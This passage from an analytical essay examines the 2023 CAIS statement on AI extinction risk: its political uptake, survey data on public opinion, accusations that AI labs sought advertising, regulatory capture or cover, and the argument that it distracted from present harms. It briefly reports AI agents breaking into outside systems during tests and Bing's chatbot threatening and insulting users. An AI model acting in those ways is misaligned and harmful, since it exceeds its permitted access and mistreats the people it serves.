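Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence six weeks before Sunak did, on 13 September, in her annual speech to the European Parliament, the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*. She praised the EU's digital laws, said that AI would improve healthcare and help with climate change, and then told members not to underestimate the threats. Like Sunak, she introduced the sentence as the words of hundreds of experts. ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency, reported that she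 proposed a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for the United Nations.

Some politicians signed the statement, including Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

### How much credit the statement deserves

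Most of what governments did about AI in 2023 can't be credited to the statement, because they had already started. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the Associated Press reported on the day of the launch that the EU expected to approve it later in 2023. The Biden administration was already rolling out AI initiatives on 4 May, when Vice President Harris met the company heads (Boak, 2023, *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks*). Sunak's meeting on 24 May also came before the statement.

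Some signers could also influence governments more directly. Hassabis advised the British government and could tell Sunak his views in person. If Sunak took extinction more seriously in October than in March, a few private conversations might explain the change as well as the public statement does.

The statement's own contribution was smaller but easier to trace. Reporters asked the White House about extinction on two consecutive days, both times because of the statement. It was short enough for Sunak and von der Leyen to read out in full, and hundreds of people had signed it. They could therefore bring up human extinction by reporting what signatories such as Hinton and Bengio thought, rather than risk ridicule by saying on their own authority that AI may kill everyone.

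The drawback of this convenience was that leaders could endorse the statement without committing to a specific policy, since it recommends nothing in particular. Von der Leyen could fairly cite it in support of a scientific panel, and Sunak could fairly quote it while keeping his light-touch policy. Quoting the pause letter with approval would have been much harder for them, since they would have had to say whether they supported a pause.

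### What Americans thought of the sentence

CAIS cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans agreed that AI could threaten the future of humanity. Reuters published the poll on 17 May, so it measured opinion before the statement existed. Its wording was also broader than the statement's, and someone who feared mass unemployment or a surveillance state could have agreed without believing that AI would kill anyone.

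A better measure came from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close links to effective altruism, which asked Americans about the sentence itself on 2 and 3 June 2023. Jamie Elsey and David Moss, who wrote the report, used an online panel and kept the answers of 2,407 adults who passed attention checks. Because people who answer online surveys are not representative of the country, Elsey and Moss modelled how the answers varied with age, education, income, party and other traits, and used the model to estimate how US adults as a whole would have answered.

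A survey estimated that 59% of American adults agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, while 58% supported it and 22% opposed it. Each respondent answered both questions, in random order, so the similar figures suggest that the result doesn't depend on the choice of verb. Disagreement was highest among people aged 18 to 24, though an estimated majority of them were still in favour.

Agreeing with a sentence in a survey commits no one to anything, and the statement was easy to agree with for the same reasons it was easy to sign. Elsey and Moss warned that agreement might not mean support for any specific policy. Rethink Priorities later reported that the public was substantially less concerned about AI than about nuclear weapons or the climate. Many Americans evidently agreed that AI belonged alongside nuclear war as a priority while worrying about it much less. These views are compatible,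 since a country can care unequally about its priorities, but the 59% agreement figure doesn't show how people ranked the risks.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined people's reasons for disagreeing. The most common was that other problems should come first. Of those who disagreed, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them agreed that it might be dangerous in other ways. Smaller groups thought that humans would keep AI under control (8.8%) or that it wasn't sophisticated enough to do harm (5%). If these shares hold for the 26% of American adults who disagreed in the main survey, only about 6% of all adults disagreed because they didn't believe AI would cause extinction. Far more people than that thought extinction from AI was unlikely, so many must have agreed with the statement despite putting the odds very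 low.

### How likely the public thought extinction was

Respondents to the June survey also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, the median 15% and the most common about 1%. An estimated 13% of adults would have said exactly zero.

A few very high answers are enough to make these figures differ so much. In an invented example, ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60 and 83%. Their average is 26%, their median 15% and their most common answer 1%. A headline saying that Americans see a 26% chance of extinction would be close to the views of only two of the ten.

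Even the median should be read with caution. In April, Rethink Priorities asked how likely extinction from AI was, with worded options, and an estimated 66% of adults chose "not at all likely". Two months later, most people gave a figure well above zero. Some may have become more worried in between, but such a large shift would be very surprising. The simpler explanation is that people who think extinction is "not at all likely" will still enter 1%, 5% or even 10% when asked for a number. The public's median was about three times the one AI researchers gave in 2023, but the researchers answered a broader question, so the medians aren't directly comparable.

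In both months, Rethink Priorities asked adults the same question about how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. The results are the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of the statement. In June 68% of adults worried "only a little bit" or not at all. The share who answered "not at all" had fallen from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" had risen from 21% to 24%. Elsey and Moss estimated that a randomly chosen adult from the June survey would be more worried than one from the earlier survey 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Hinton's resignation and Altman's testimony also fell between the surveys, so even if the whole increase was real, the statement can account for only part of a very small effect. However, the June survey took place only three days after the launch, and it measured everyday worry, which is a poor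 guide to what people think a government should do.

Results like these have persuaded some campaigners that extinction is the wrong thing to talk about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to build public support for AI policy, concludes that telling people directly about the most severe risks, with the CAIS statement as its leading example, is unlikely to produce the civil movement it advocates. The 2023 survey is consistent with that view, since most Americans agreed with the statement but few worried much about AI. However, CAIS wrote the statement mainly to get experts talking, and the survey didn't test whether a sentence about scams or lost jobs would have worried people more.

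## The charge that it served the AI companies

Many readers first reacted to the statement by asking what its corporate signers stood to gain. When it reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, the two top comments accused the labs of attempting regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. Three days after the launch, Wong (2023) interviewed five of the sceptics in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, an article for The Atlantic.

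Critics made three accusations between them, which people often confuse. The first is that executives who call AI deadly are advertising it. The second is regulatory capture, meaning that they want regulation because it would hurt their competitors more than it hurts them. The third is that they want cover, or credit for being worried while they continue to race to build AI. A company seeking capture needs the rules to pass, while one seeking cover can benefit from asking for rules that never do. The best evidence is therefore what the companies did when lawmakers proposed actual rules.

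Different signers may also have had different motives. Schneier, who had regretted signing, wrote in *AI Risks* (October 2023) that deeply divided factions lay behind almost all the public declarations about AI. Some people feared a distant future, some were alarmed by chatbots and deepfakes, and some were "motivated by potential business revenue".

### Advertising

Outsiders can't easily judge how capable an AI system is, so they take hints from the people who make it. If those people say their technology might kill everyone, outsiders infer that it must be powerful. The fear of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful", Bender told Wong, who concluded that an investor would feel foolish to stay out. The technology columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that doomsaying served Altman's marketing, and the Los Angeles Times repeated his remark at the end of its report on the statement.

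The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote that the industry's leaders were "essentially saying 'hold me back!'", like a would-be street fighter who relies on his friends to restrain him so that nobody finds out whether he can fight. Popular Science quoted this in its story about the statement, but the longer extract in CXOToday's *Advanced AI and Extinction Risk* shows that Rushkoff was writing about the pause letter, which the heads of the big labs had not signed. His evidence that they were bluffing was that ChatGPT could not work out whether a pound of feathers or five pounds of lead weighed more. That was a fair criticism of a chatbot in early 2023, but the signers were worried about later systems. Rushkoff was milder about the statement's signers in an email to Popular Science: "They mean well. Most of them."

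About five in six signers worked for none of the three frontier labs, so they were not selling a chatbot. Professors can also gain from excitement about AI, through grants, students and consulting work, but much less directly.

The advertising argument also works only if the warning attracts someone. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in 'risk of extinction'* quoted Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who asked when tech entrepreneurs had ever told the public that their technology could wipe out humanity. A bank that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions gains nothing from a hint that the chatbot's successors may escape control. Investors are a more likely audience, because they are buying a share in whatever the technology becomes. But Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, four months before the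 statement, and ChatGPT's popularity explains the rush of investment well enough without any warnings.

Some of the executives had also held these views before they had much to advertise. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, when DeepMind was a tiny start-up. A cynic could answer that a young company also needs investors and staff, and that talk of enormous stakes helps attract both. But most of the field thought such talk was silly in 2011, so it probably wouldn't have impressed many people.

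If advertising were the main motive, executives would stress the danger to investors and play it down to legislators, who can respond with restrictions. Altman did not play it down in his Senate testimony of May 2023. This counts against a deliberate sales pitch, but Bender's observation about the effect could still be right, because even a sincere warning can make a product look impressive.

### Regulatory capture

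The capture argument is about the cost of regulation. On 4 June 2023 The Telegraph argued that large companies can manage heavy regulation, while for new entrants it "can be a killer". Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a licence to train AI models requires $20 million a year of testing, legal work and paperwork. A company with $2 billion in revenue would spend 1% of it on the licence, but a start-up with $10 million in revenue couldn't afford one. The large company would lose $20 million a year but would no longer face competition from start-ups that small.

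Open-source developers have a further problem. They publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and modify it, and they can't take the weights back. A licence that required developers to monitor how people use a model, or to be able to switch it off, would end open release whatever the developer's size. Hassabis has himself warned that a company has "no real recourse to pull it back" once an open model is out. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) quoted him in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece that argued the "true purpose" of AI regulation was to suppress open-source innovation and deter start-ups.

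The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had made the best-known version of the argument in June 2023, in an essay on the a16z website. He borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's idea that restrictions tend to be backed both by people with moral reasons and by people who stand to profit. Baptists wanted alcohol banned because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers wanted it banned because they could then sell illegal liquor at a high price. Andreessen said the bootleggers in AI were chief executives who would make more money as part of a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). His example was American banking reform after the 2008 crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks are now much larger.

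Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*, asked which companies Andreessen meant, but a spokesperson for his firm declined to give examples. Confino also noted that Andreessen sat on the board of Meta, which publishes the weights of its models. His firm invests in the start-ups that a licence would burden. If a financial interest were enough to refute an argument, Andreessen's argument would fail along with Altman's. Andreessen accepted in principle that it "isn't sufficient" to impugn the motives of those who warn about AI, but later in the same essay he called AI risk a cult and people with jobs in AI safety paid "doomers".

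A commercial motive could explain why AI companies supported the statement, but it wouldn't show that the statement is false. It is a good reason to look for assessments of the risk from people without that motive, and Hinton, Bengio and the surveys of researchers provide them.

Andrew Ng expressed puzzlement in June 2023, but in October he told The Australian Financial Review that large companies that would rather not compete with open source were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reported that he supported "thoughtful regulation" but thought licensing would crush innovation. Hinton replied that his leaving Google to speak freely about the existential threat did not fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy.

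LeCun then told Hinton that he and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open models, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). Hinton's departure from Google is a good answer to Ng, who said that companies had created the fear. But it doesn't answer LeCun, because Hinton could be entirely honest and still be useful to a company that wanted a licence system.

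Regulatory capture does happen. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported the 2009 law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco. Its smaller rivals opposed the law, and some called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it hard for smaller brands to catch up with the leader.

The statement doesn't mention licences, and a signer could oppose them. But Altman had proposed licensing to the Senate two weeks earlier, so people understandably read the statement and his proposal together. The magazine Reason wrote that his appeal might well be altruistic ("who can know?") but that a market sheltered by government would also give OpenAI an advantage in setting the standards for everyone else. Altman had told the senators that he did not want to slow down smaller start-ups or open-source projects. Whether a licence would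 do so depends mostly on the threshold at which it applied. Musk replied to Ng that the risk came from "giant supercomputer clusters that cost billions of dollars", not from a start-up in a garage. A rule that covered only such clusters would not affect small start-ups, but it would still restrict a rich company with open models, such as Meta.

The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suspected CAIS as well as the labs. On the day of the launch, he noted that its funding was opaque and speculated that the publicity about AI's dangers might be linked to AI executives' calls for more regulation. The Los Angeles Times, which reported his remarks, added that social media companies such as Facebook had asked for regulation in the past and were then included in the discussions. CAIS did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about its funding. Its largest grants on record came from Open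 Philanthropy, not a lab, but Open Philanthropy had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, had sat on OpenAI's board and was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grants, had invested in Anthropic. Both men signed the statement. Readers could reasonably have wanted to know about these ties in May 2023, but CAIS's later actions, described below, make it hard to argue that it was working for the labs.

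### Cover

Wong described the motive of seeking cover as telling the public, "don't get mad at us; we begged them to regulate our product". As earlier cases, he cited Mark Zuckerberg, who told Congress in 2018 that he would welcome "the right regulation" of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who asked Congress for clear cryptocurrency rules in early 2022, months before his exchange, FTX, collapsed.

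The argument assumes that people give credit for professed concern without checking what follows, and that professing it places little burden on a company. The statement fits this argument well because it proposes no specific measures. A company looking for cover would praise regulation in general, oppose particular laws when they came close to passing, and prefer remedies that were a long way off. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, told Wong that people had been discussing a new AI agency in 2015, and called Altman's proposal "warmed-up leftovers". Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, thought that such an agency would take decades to set up.

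Above all, the company would keep building. Bender asked, "If you think this is so dangerous, why are you still building it?" Litan attributed the continued work to competitive pressure. As an example, Fortune quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and later a signer. Explaining in March 2023 why the company kept technical details of GPT-4 secret, he had said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". Many people at the labs add that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it is better for careful people to lead. Each lab can say this about the others, so the argument can keep a race going among people who all say they are afraid of it.

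Executives who keep building AI may still sincerely fear it. A lab that stopped by itself would lose its customers and staff, its rivals would continue, and the danger might hardly change. Hendrycks told Wong that the public had to end the "AI arms race between these corporations", and that the executives' signatures could be a sign of genuine concern. But if the executives are trapped in such a race, which is their best defence, they should support a law that binds all their rivals at once, because it would remove the competitive pressure and, with it, their excuse for continuing.

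Defenders also argue that a public warning can expose a company to liability. If a company has said that its technology could kill people, the victims of an accident can quote it in court to show that it knew of the danger. Tobacco companies spent decades denying that cigarettes caused cancer, partly for this reason. The argument is weaker for the statement than for an ordinary product warning, because no one could sue after human extinction and the statement was about AI in general, not a particular product such as ChatGPT. It is stronger for smaller disasters, and there was soon a test here too of how much liability the companies would accept.

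### What each motive predicts

A signature on the statement is compatible with all of these motives. Laws separate them better.

| Proposal | A company seeking capture | A company seeking cover | A sincerely worried company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general call for regulation | Supports it | Supports it | Supports it |
| A costly licence for every developer | Supports it | Resists it once it might pass | Could go either way |
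| Strict duties for the largest developers only | Resists them | Resists them | Supports them, even at some cost |
| One national law replacing state laws | Supports it if it can shape the law | Supports it if the law is weak | Supports it if the law is strong |

A company worried about AI risk can also oppose a badly written bill, so one case is weak evidence. The three labs' positions over several years are better evidence, and they differ.

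### OpenAI

OpenAI was lobbying to soften the EU's AI Act before it signed the statement. In September 2022 it sent European officials a paper, which TIME later obtained, arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk. High-risk systems face the strictest requirements of any the Act permits. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 did not put general-purpose systems in that category, but other companies had lobbied for the same thing, and how much OpenAI influenced the decision is unknown.

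In the week before the statement came out, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in the EU if the new rules were too strict. After a backlash he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. DW's report on the statement mentioned the threat alongside his frequent calls for regulation. Bender told Wong that "actual, sensible regulation" seemed to threaten the business model. Altman's EU threat came only eight days after he told the Senate that government intervention would be critical, though a company can support regulation and still object to a particular law.

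A California bill, SB 1047, provided a clearer test in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them if their failures led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, CAIS's lobbying arm, co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. So the statement's publisher and its two most famous signers backed a bill addressing the kind of disaster they had warned of, and its threshold was far above what most start-ups could spend.

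OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 to oppose the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and could drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle the matter. Two researchers who had left OpenAI over safety concerns replied in a letter to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and was now opposing it. More than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies also urged Newsom to sign the bill. He vetoed it in September.

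Andreessen's firm and Ng fought the bill too, because they thought it would hurt start-ups and open source. This is awkward for the theory that OpenAI was using the fear of extinction to get rules that would crush its small competitors. When such rules were on offer, at least in the eyes of those who feared them, OpenAI sided with the investors in its competitors. (Opponents of SB 1047 found a bootlegger on the other side. Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and might have found customers under the law. He gave up his shares in July 2024.)

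In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be to create a European-style system in which the government had to approve AI in advance, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". His answer counts against one possible defence of the capture theory, that OpenAI wanted a friendly federal regulator instead of a state law enforced through the courts. Cruz's wording was hostile, and the licence Altman had supported in 2023 was only for the most powerful models. Still, a licence is a form of prior approval, and it is hard to find evidence that OpenAI campaigned for one between the 2023 and 2025 hearings.

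OpenAI spent much of 2025 trying to limit state laws. In August it wrote to Newsom, warning that "a patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without improving safety (OpenAI 2025). It asked that California treat a company as meeting the state's requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with the federal government. OpenAI signed the European code, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act and which includes a chapter on catastrophic risks. Also in August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became one of the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against strict AI rules. Andreessen's firm was another early backer. Brockman had co-written the May 2023 blog post that proposed an international agency for superintelligence.

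OpenAI's public position changed considerably in 2026. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that it was backing a global body to govern AI, much like the one in that blog post. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework built on the state safety laws it had resisted the year before. In August the company asked California to add requirements to SB 53, which Newsom had signed in September 2025 as a weaker successor to SB 1047. An expert told Fortune (2026) that preventing an AI-fuelled catastrophe might be part of OpenAI's intention, but only part.

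On 9 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the company wanted itself and its competitors to be subject to common testing, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory evaluations before release. The article noted that European officials had just agreed to scale back similar rules. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* lists four state bills that OpenAI supported at the same time, covering independent safety assessments, standards for auditors, children's use of companion chatbots and screening against biological threats.

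This is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the duties are specific and OpenAI would have to meet them. A Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI called on the US to introduce mandatory safety rules*, adds that the rules should mainly affect a few large laboratories, not start-ups or researchers away from the frontier. If the final law kept to that, Andreessen's warning that nobody could enter the AI business without "fleets of lawyers" would be mostly wrong.

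Lehane's call also has less flattering explanations. He made it after AI agents from OpenAI and other developers had got into outside systems during tests, and while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). A company in that position has good reasons to want to look responsible. It may also expect regulation anyway and prefer to help write it.

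Lehane also promised support for state bills "until Congress acts". A national law could cancel the state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. The blueprint came out at about the same time as a 269-page draft federal bill, and Zvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, noted that some people worried about its pre-emption measures, although most of the complaints he saw were about those people. It would be worth losing the state laws to get a strong national law, but a weak one would leave OpenAI with fewer duties than it has now. When Lehane wrote, Congress had passed no federal framework, so nobody could yet tell which kind OpenAI would accept.

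### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is harder to assess because its parent company does most of the lobbying. Hassabis signed the statement on 30 May 2023. About two weeks later, Google told the US Commerce Department that it wanted existing regulators to deal with AI in their own industries, with advice from a central technical agency, rather than a new "Department of AI". Altman had asked the Senate for a new agency in May.

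A company that hoped to capture a licensing body would be unlikely to oppose creating one, so Google's filing is evidence against the idea that the labs signed as part of a common plan for such a body. Signing also committed people to little. Hassabis could call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority while his employer argued against the new institution that another signer wanted.

Google later wrote to Wiener objecting to SB 1047, and in March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to support federal pre-emption of state laws on frontier models. It signed the EU's code of practice that summer, but complained that the code and the AI Act risked slowing Europe's development of AI. This is ordinary behaviour for a large company that wants light and uniform rules. The cover argument fits Google only loosely, because Google did not ask for regulation the way Altman had. Hassabis got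 whatever credit came from signing, but he may well have meant what he signed, and Google's lobbying doesn't show whether he did.

### Anthropic

Anthropic also objected to SB 1047 at first. In July 2024 it asked Wiener to drop several provisions, including the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had happened. Wiener made many of the changes. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", adding that he was not certain. The letter was not an endorsement, and Anthropic had helped to weaken the bill, but Anthropic was the only one of the three labs to tell the governor that the bill was probably worth having.

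The gap widened in 2025. When Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, Amodei argued against it in the New York Times, and the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In September Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and that the industry's own fund was opposing. The cover argument gives no reason to expect any of this, because a company that only wanted to look concerned had no need to fund campaigns against the side its competitors supported.

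Regulatory capture is the more natural accusation against Anthropic, and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made it in October 2025. He said the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". But SB 53 puts its main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is unlikely to drive out start-ups. A subtler version of Sacks's charge is harder to dismiss, that a company that markets itself as careful can gain when the law requires care. SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework, and Anthropic had published one in 2023, so it had less to do to comply than a rival starting from nothing.

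But a sincerely worried company would also have written its safety framework early and then asked lawmakers to make others do the same, so this conduct fits either motive. The motives would lead to different conduct on a rule that hurt Anthropic in particular, such as a legal limit on how fast it could train new models.

### Which of the claims the record supports

The record best supports the cover claim, mainly against OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Altman called for regulation in general, but his company opposed or tried to narrow specific laws in Europe and California. The sincere but trapped company described above should have welcomed at least one of them. OpenAI said it wanted federal rules, which would be more convincing if it had pushed as hard for those as it did against the state ones. Its 2026 proposals are a real change, but they can't show what Altman had in mind when he signed three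 years earlier. The cover claim is much weaker against Anthropic.

Events in the same years weaken the 2023 version of the capture claim, which was that the big labs would use the fear of extinction to win a licensing system and shut out newcomers. Google opposed the agency, Altman turned against prior approval, and OpenAI's president and Andreessen's firm gave money to the same political fund. CAIS later sponsored a law that OpenAI and Google both opposed. Capture is still a concern about any federal law that Congress writes now, with OpenAI's proposals in front of it. The details to watch are the size threshold, the treatment of open models and who approves the auditors. LeCun's point about sincere scientists will matter too, because legislators will quote Hinton whichever version they pass.

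None of this settles the advertising claim, since a company's position on a California bill is weak evidence of why investors like it. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, and American law punishes companies that mislead investors about risks. Lawyers will soften whatever the companies write about losing control of their systems, but it will be harder to dismiss as marketing than the 2023 statement, whose signers gave up nothing by signing.

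## The charge that it drew attention from present harms

Some of the companies' critics also complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, surveillance, misinformation and exploited labour. The complaint applied even to signers who sold nothing, and it was older than the statement. In mid-May 2023, soon after Hinton left Google, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned about science fiction "dressed up as science" and asked readers to concentrate on today's problems.

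When the statement came out, Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), told Popular Science that hypothetical risks were distracting the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today". Baker's examples included discriminatory algorithms, companies that profit from stolen data, and the resources AI consumes while the climate worsens. DAIR also reposted its response to the pause letter, in which it had traced the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and called on regulators to work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

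Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, spoke the following week at RightsCon, a digital rights conference in Costa Rica. Ryan-Mosley (2023), in *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*, a newsletter for MIT Technology Review, quoted her as saying that "ascribing agency to a tool is a mistake, and that is a diversion tactic". Someone who says that an AI "decided" to refuse a loan leaves out the bank that bought the system and the firm that built it. This is a reasonable worry about responsibility, and it holds even if a later AI could act on its own. Gebru also complained that Hinton had compared GPT-4 to a butterfly a few months earlier and was now calling it an existential risk. This point was weaker, because anyone who thinks a system is very powerful may both admire it and fear what comes next.

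Frederike Kaltheuner, who led Human Rights Watch's work on technology, asked, "Whose extinction?" She said marginalised people were already being harmed and called the talk of a threat to all humanity "a bit cynical". Ryan-Mosley pointed to documented cases of welfare agencies using discriminatory algorithms to score people for fraud risk, facial recognition working less well on darker-skinned women than on white men, and low-paid workers developing post-traumatic stress while making ChatGPT's output less toxic. Kaltheuner was especially worried that companies would offer chatbots as mental health therapy, which they weren't designed to provide.

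The journal *Nature* sided with the critics in an editorial that June. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), its editors mainly complained that talk of doom encouraged nations to race each other, which suited the technology companies, and that it let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editors comparing the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand".

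### The people in control

Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan responded to the statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They took "risk of extinction from AI" to imply an AI acting on its own. They argued that a "rogue human" would become dangerous long before a rogue AI, because a person misusing AI could do the same damage with a much less capable system. As an objection to the statement, this is weaker than it seems, since a signer could have had human misuse in mind.

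Their larger point was that history suggests the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it and use it to become richer and more powerful. Lazar and his co-authors did not want the people who profit from the fire to "be trusted as the firefighters", because the executives who had signed the statement were best placed to use AI in this way, and the regulations they proposed would strengthen their position.

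They also argued that executives who believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Researchers who believed it should stop trying to make the systems safe and call for their elimination. If the signers thought the danger was further off, harms that were already happening should come first.

The test ignores dangers one or two decades away. Brauner and Chan (2023), who signed the statement and helped to write it and collect signatures, answered the distraction charge in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an article for TIME. They cited Hinton's estimate that AI could broadly surpass human abilities within five to 20 years, and pointed out that climate policy regularly looks that far ahead. They thought 20 years was little time to build the global institutions the technology would need. A signer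 who accepted this could sensibly leave today's data centres running and still want governments to start work at once.

The reply is stronger on practice. Lazar and his co-authors asked why anyone should trust society to manage future AI if it won't do the hard work of managing the AI it already has. A government that has never made a welfare office withdraw a faulty algorithm is unlikely to have the inspectors or legal powers to stop a frontier lab. They wanted institutions that would reduce existing risks and prepare for new ones, and they thought extreme risks should be part of the conversation without dominating it. They also went further than the statement, which takes no position on whether anyone should build superintelligence, and asked if there was anywhere "a democratic majority for creating such systems at all".

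### An ideology about the far future

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, thinks the neglect of present harms stems from the beliefs of some of the people worried about extinction. Torres and Gebru use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future should be a main moral priority. They argue that these beliefs produce both the promise that AGI will bring abundance and the warning that it may destroy us. Twelve days after the statement's launch, Salon published an article by Torres, asking in the headline what the "tech-bros" were worried about and answering, "It's not you and me."

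Such a belief could crowd out everything else. Suppose humanity, if it survives, will produce 10 million billion more people. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 billion expected lives, more than the number of people now alive. By that measure, no campaign against biased algorithms could compete. Gebru told TIME that it was important to look for the "ideological underpinning" of how companies develop technology, because people with a different ideology might build something else.

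The claim has some basis in the statement's origins. Open Philanthropy, CAIS's largest funder, has close links with effective altruism, and the organisers announced the statement on two forums where longtermist ideas were common.

But extinction would also kill everyone now alive, so even a signer who cared nothing for future generations could find a small chance of it alarming. Brauner and Chan wrote that many of the signers who had explained themselves feared a loss of control within this decade or the next few, well within most readers' lifetimes. The list also includes climate scientists, physicists and arms-control officials, many of whom have no known connection with the movements Torres describes. A belief can also be true even if its holders reached it through an odd philosophy or profit from it.

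Torres's argument is stronger as a prediction about what signers will prioritize. A longtermist can sincerely agree that biased algorithms are bad, campaign alongside people who fight them, and still drop the subject as soon as money or time runs short. Someone who fears for people alive today would be slower to drop it. Both kinds of signer endorsed the same sentence, and the list does not show which is which.

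### "Yes/and"

Hendrycks answered the charge on the day of the launch, naming systemic bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponisation as important and urgent risks. He said that societies can manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and.'" He told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Cheddar, that there was no reason society couldn't manage the "urgent, ongoing harms" of products that generate text and images while it started on the "potential catastrophes around the corner". The Center for AI Safety press release called it "crucial" to address the negative impacts that people around the world were already feeling. The 22-word statement, which is all that most readers saw, did not include any of these points.

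Brauner and Chan, who made a fuller case, had heard the distraction charge more often than any other concern, including the suspicion of an industry ploy. They thought it rested on a false choice because present and future harms share causes. One cause is that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. Their example was an American health system that used an algorithm to direct care to the patients who needed it most, with past spending as a stand-in for need. Because institutional racism meant that less money had been spent on Black patients, the algorithm put them behind white patients who were no sicker. The argument about extinction also centres on designers who specify the wrong goal and get exactly what they asked for, but with a far more capable system.

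The other shared cause is pressure to deploy systems quickly, with little accountability when they fail. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI-generated risk profiles for efficiency. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty by demanding money back. Brauner and Chan proposed public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of the labs, human control of critical decisions, and more money for safety and for research on social effects. The same audits might find both bias in a facial recognition system and a model that evades control.

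They conceded that work on the two problems sometimes differs, and in some cases it differs a good deal. When a government tracks dissidents with facial recognition, the system does what its owner intends, so better methods for making AI obey would help the government, not the dissidents. Low pay for data labelers is not a design fault either. The "shared causes" argument fits accidents and careless deployment better than deliberate oppression, which Lazar and his co-authors feared most.

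Some signers had worked on present harms for years. Schneier had written a book about the dangers of internet-connected devices, Dawn Song is a leading researcher in computer security and privacy, and Bengio wanted a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Their careers show that one person can care about both kinds of harm, but few critics had denied this. The critics were concerned with how newspapers, ministers and funders use their limited time and money.

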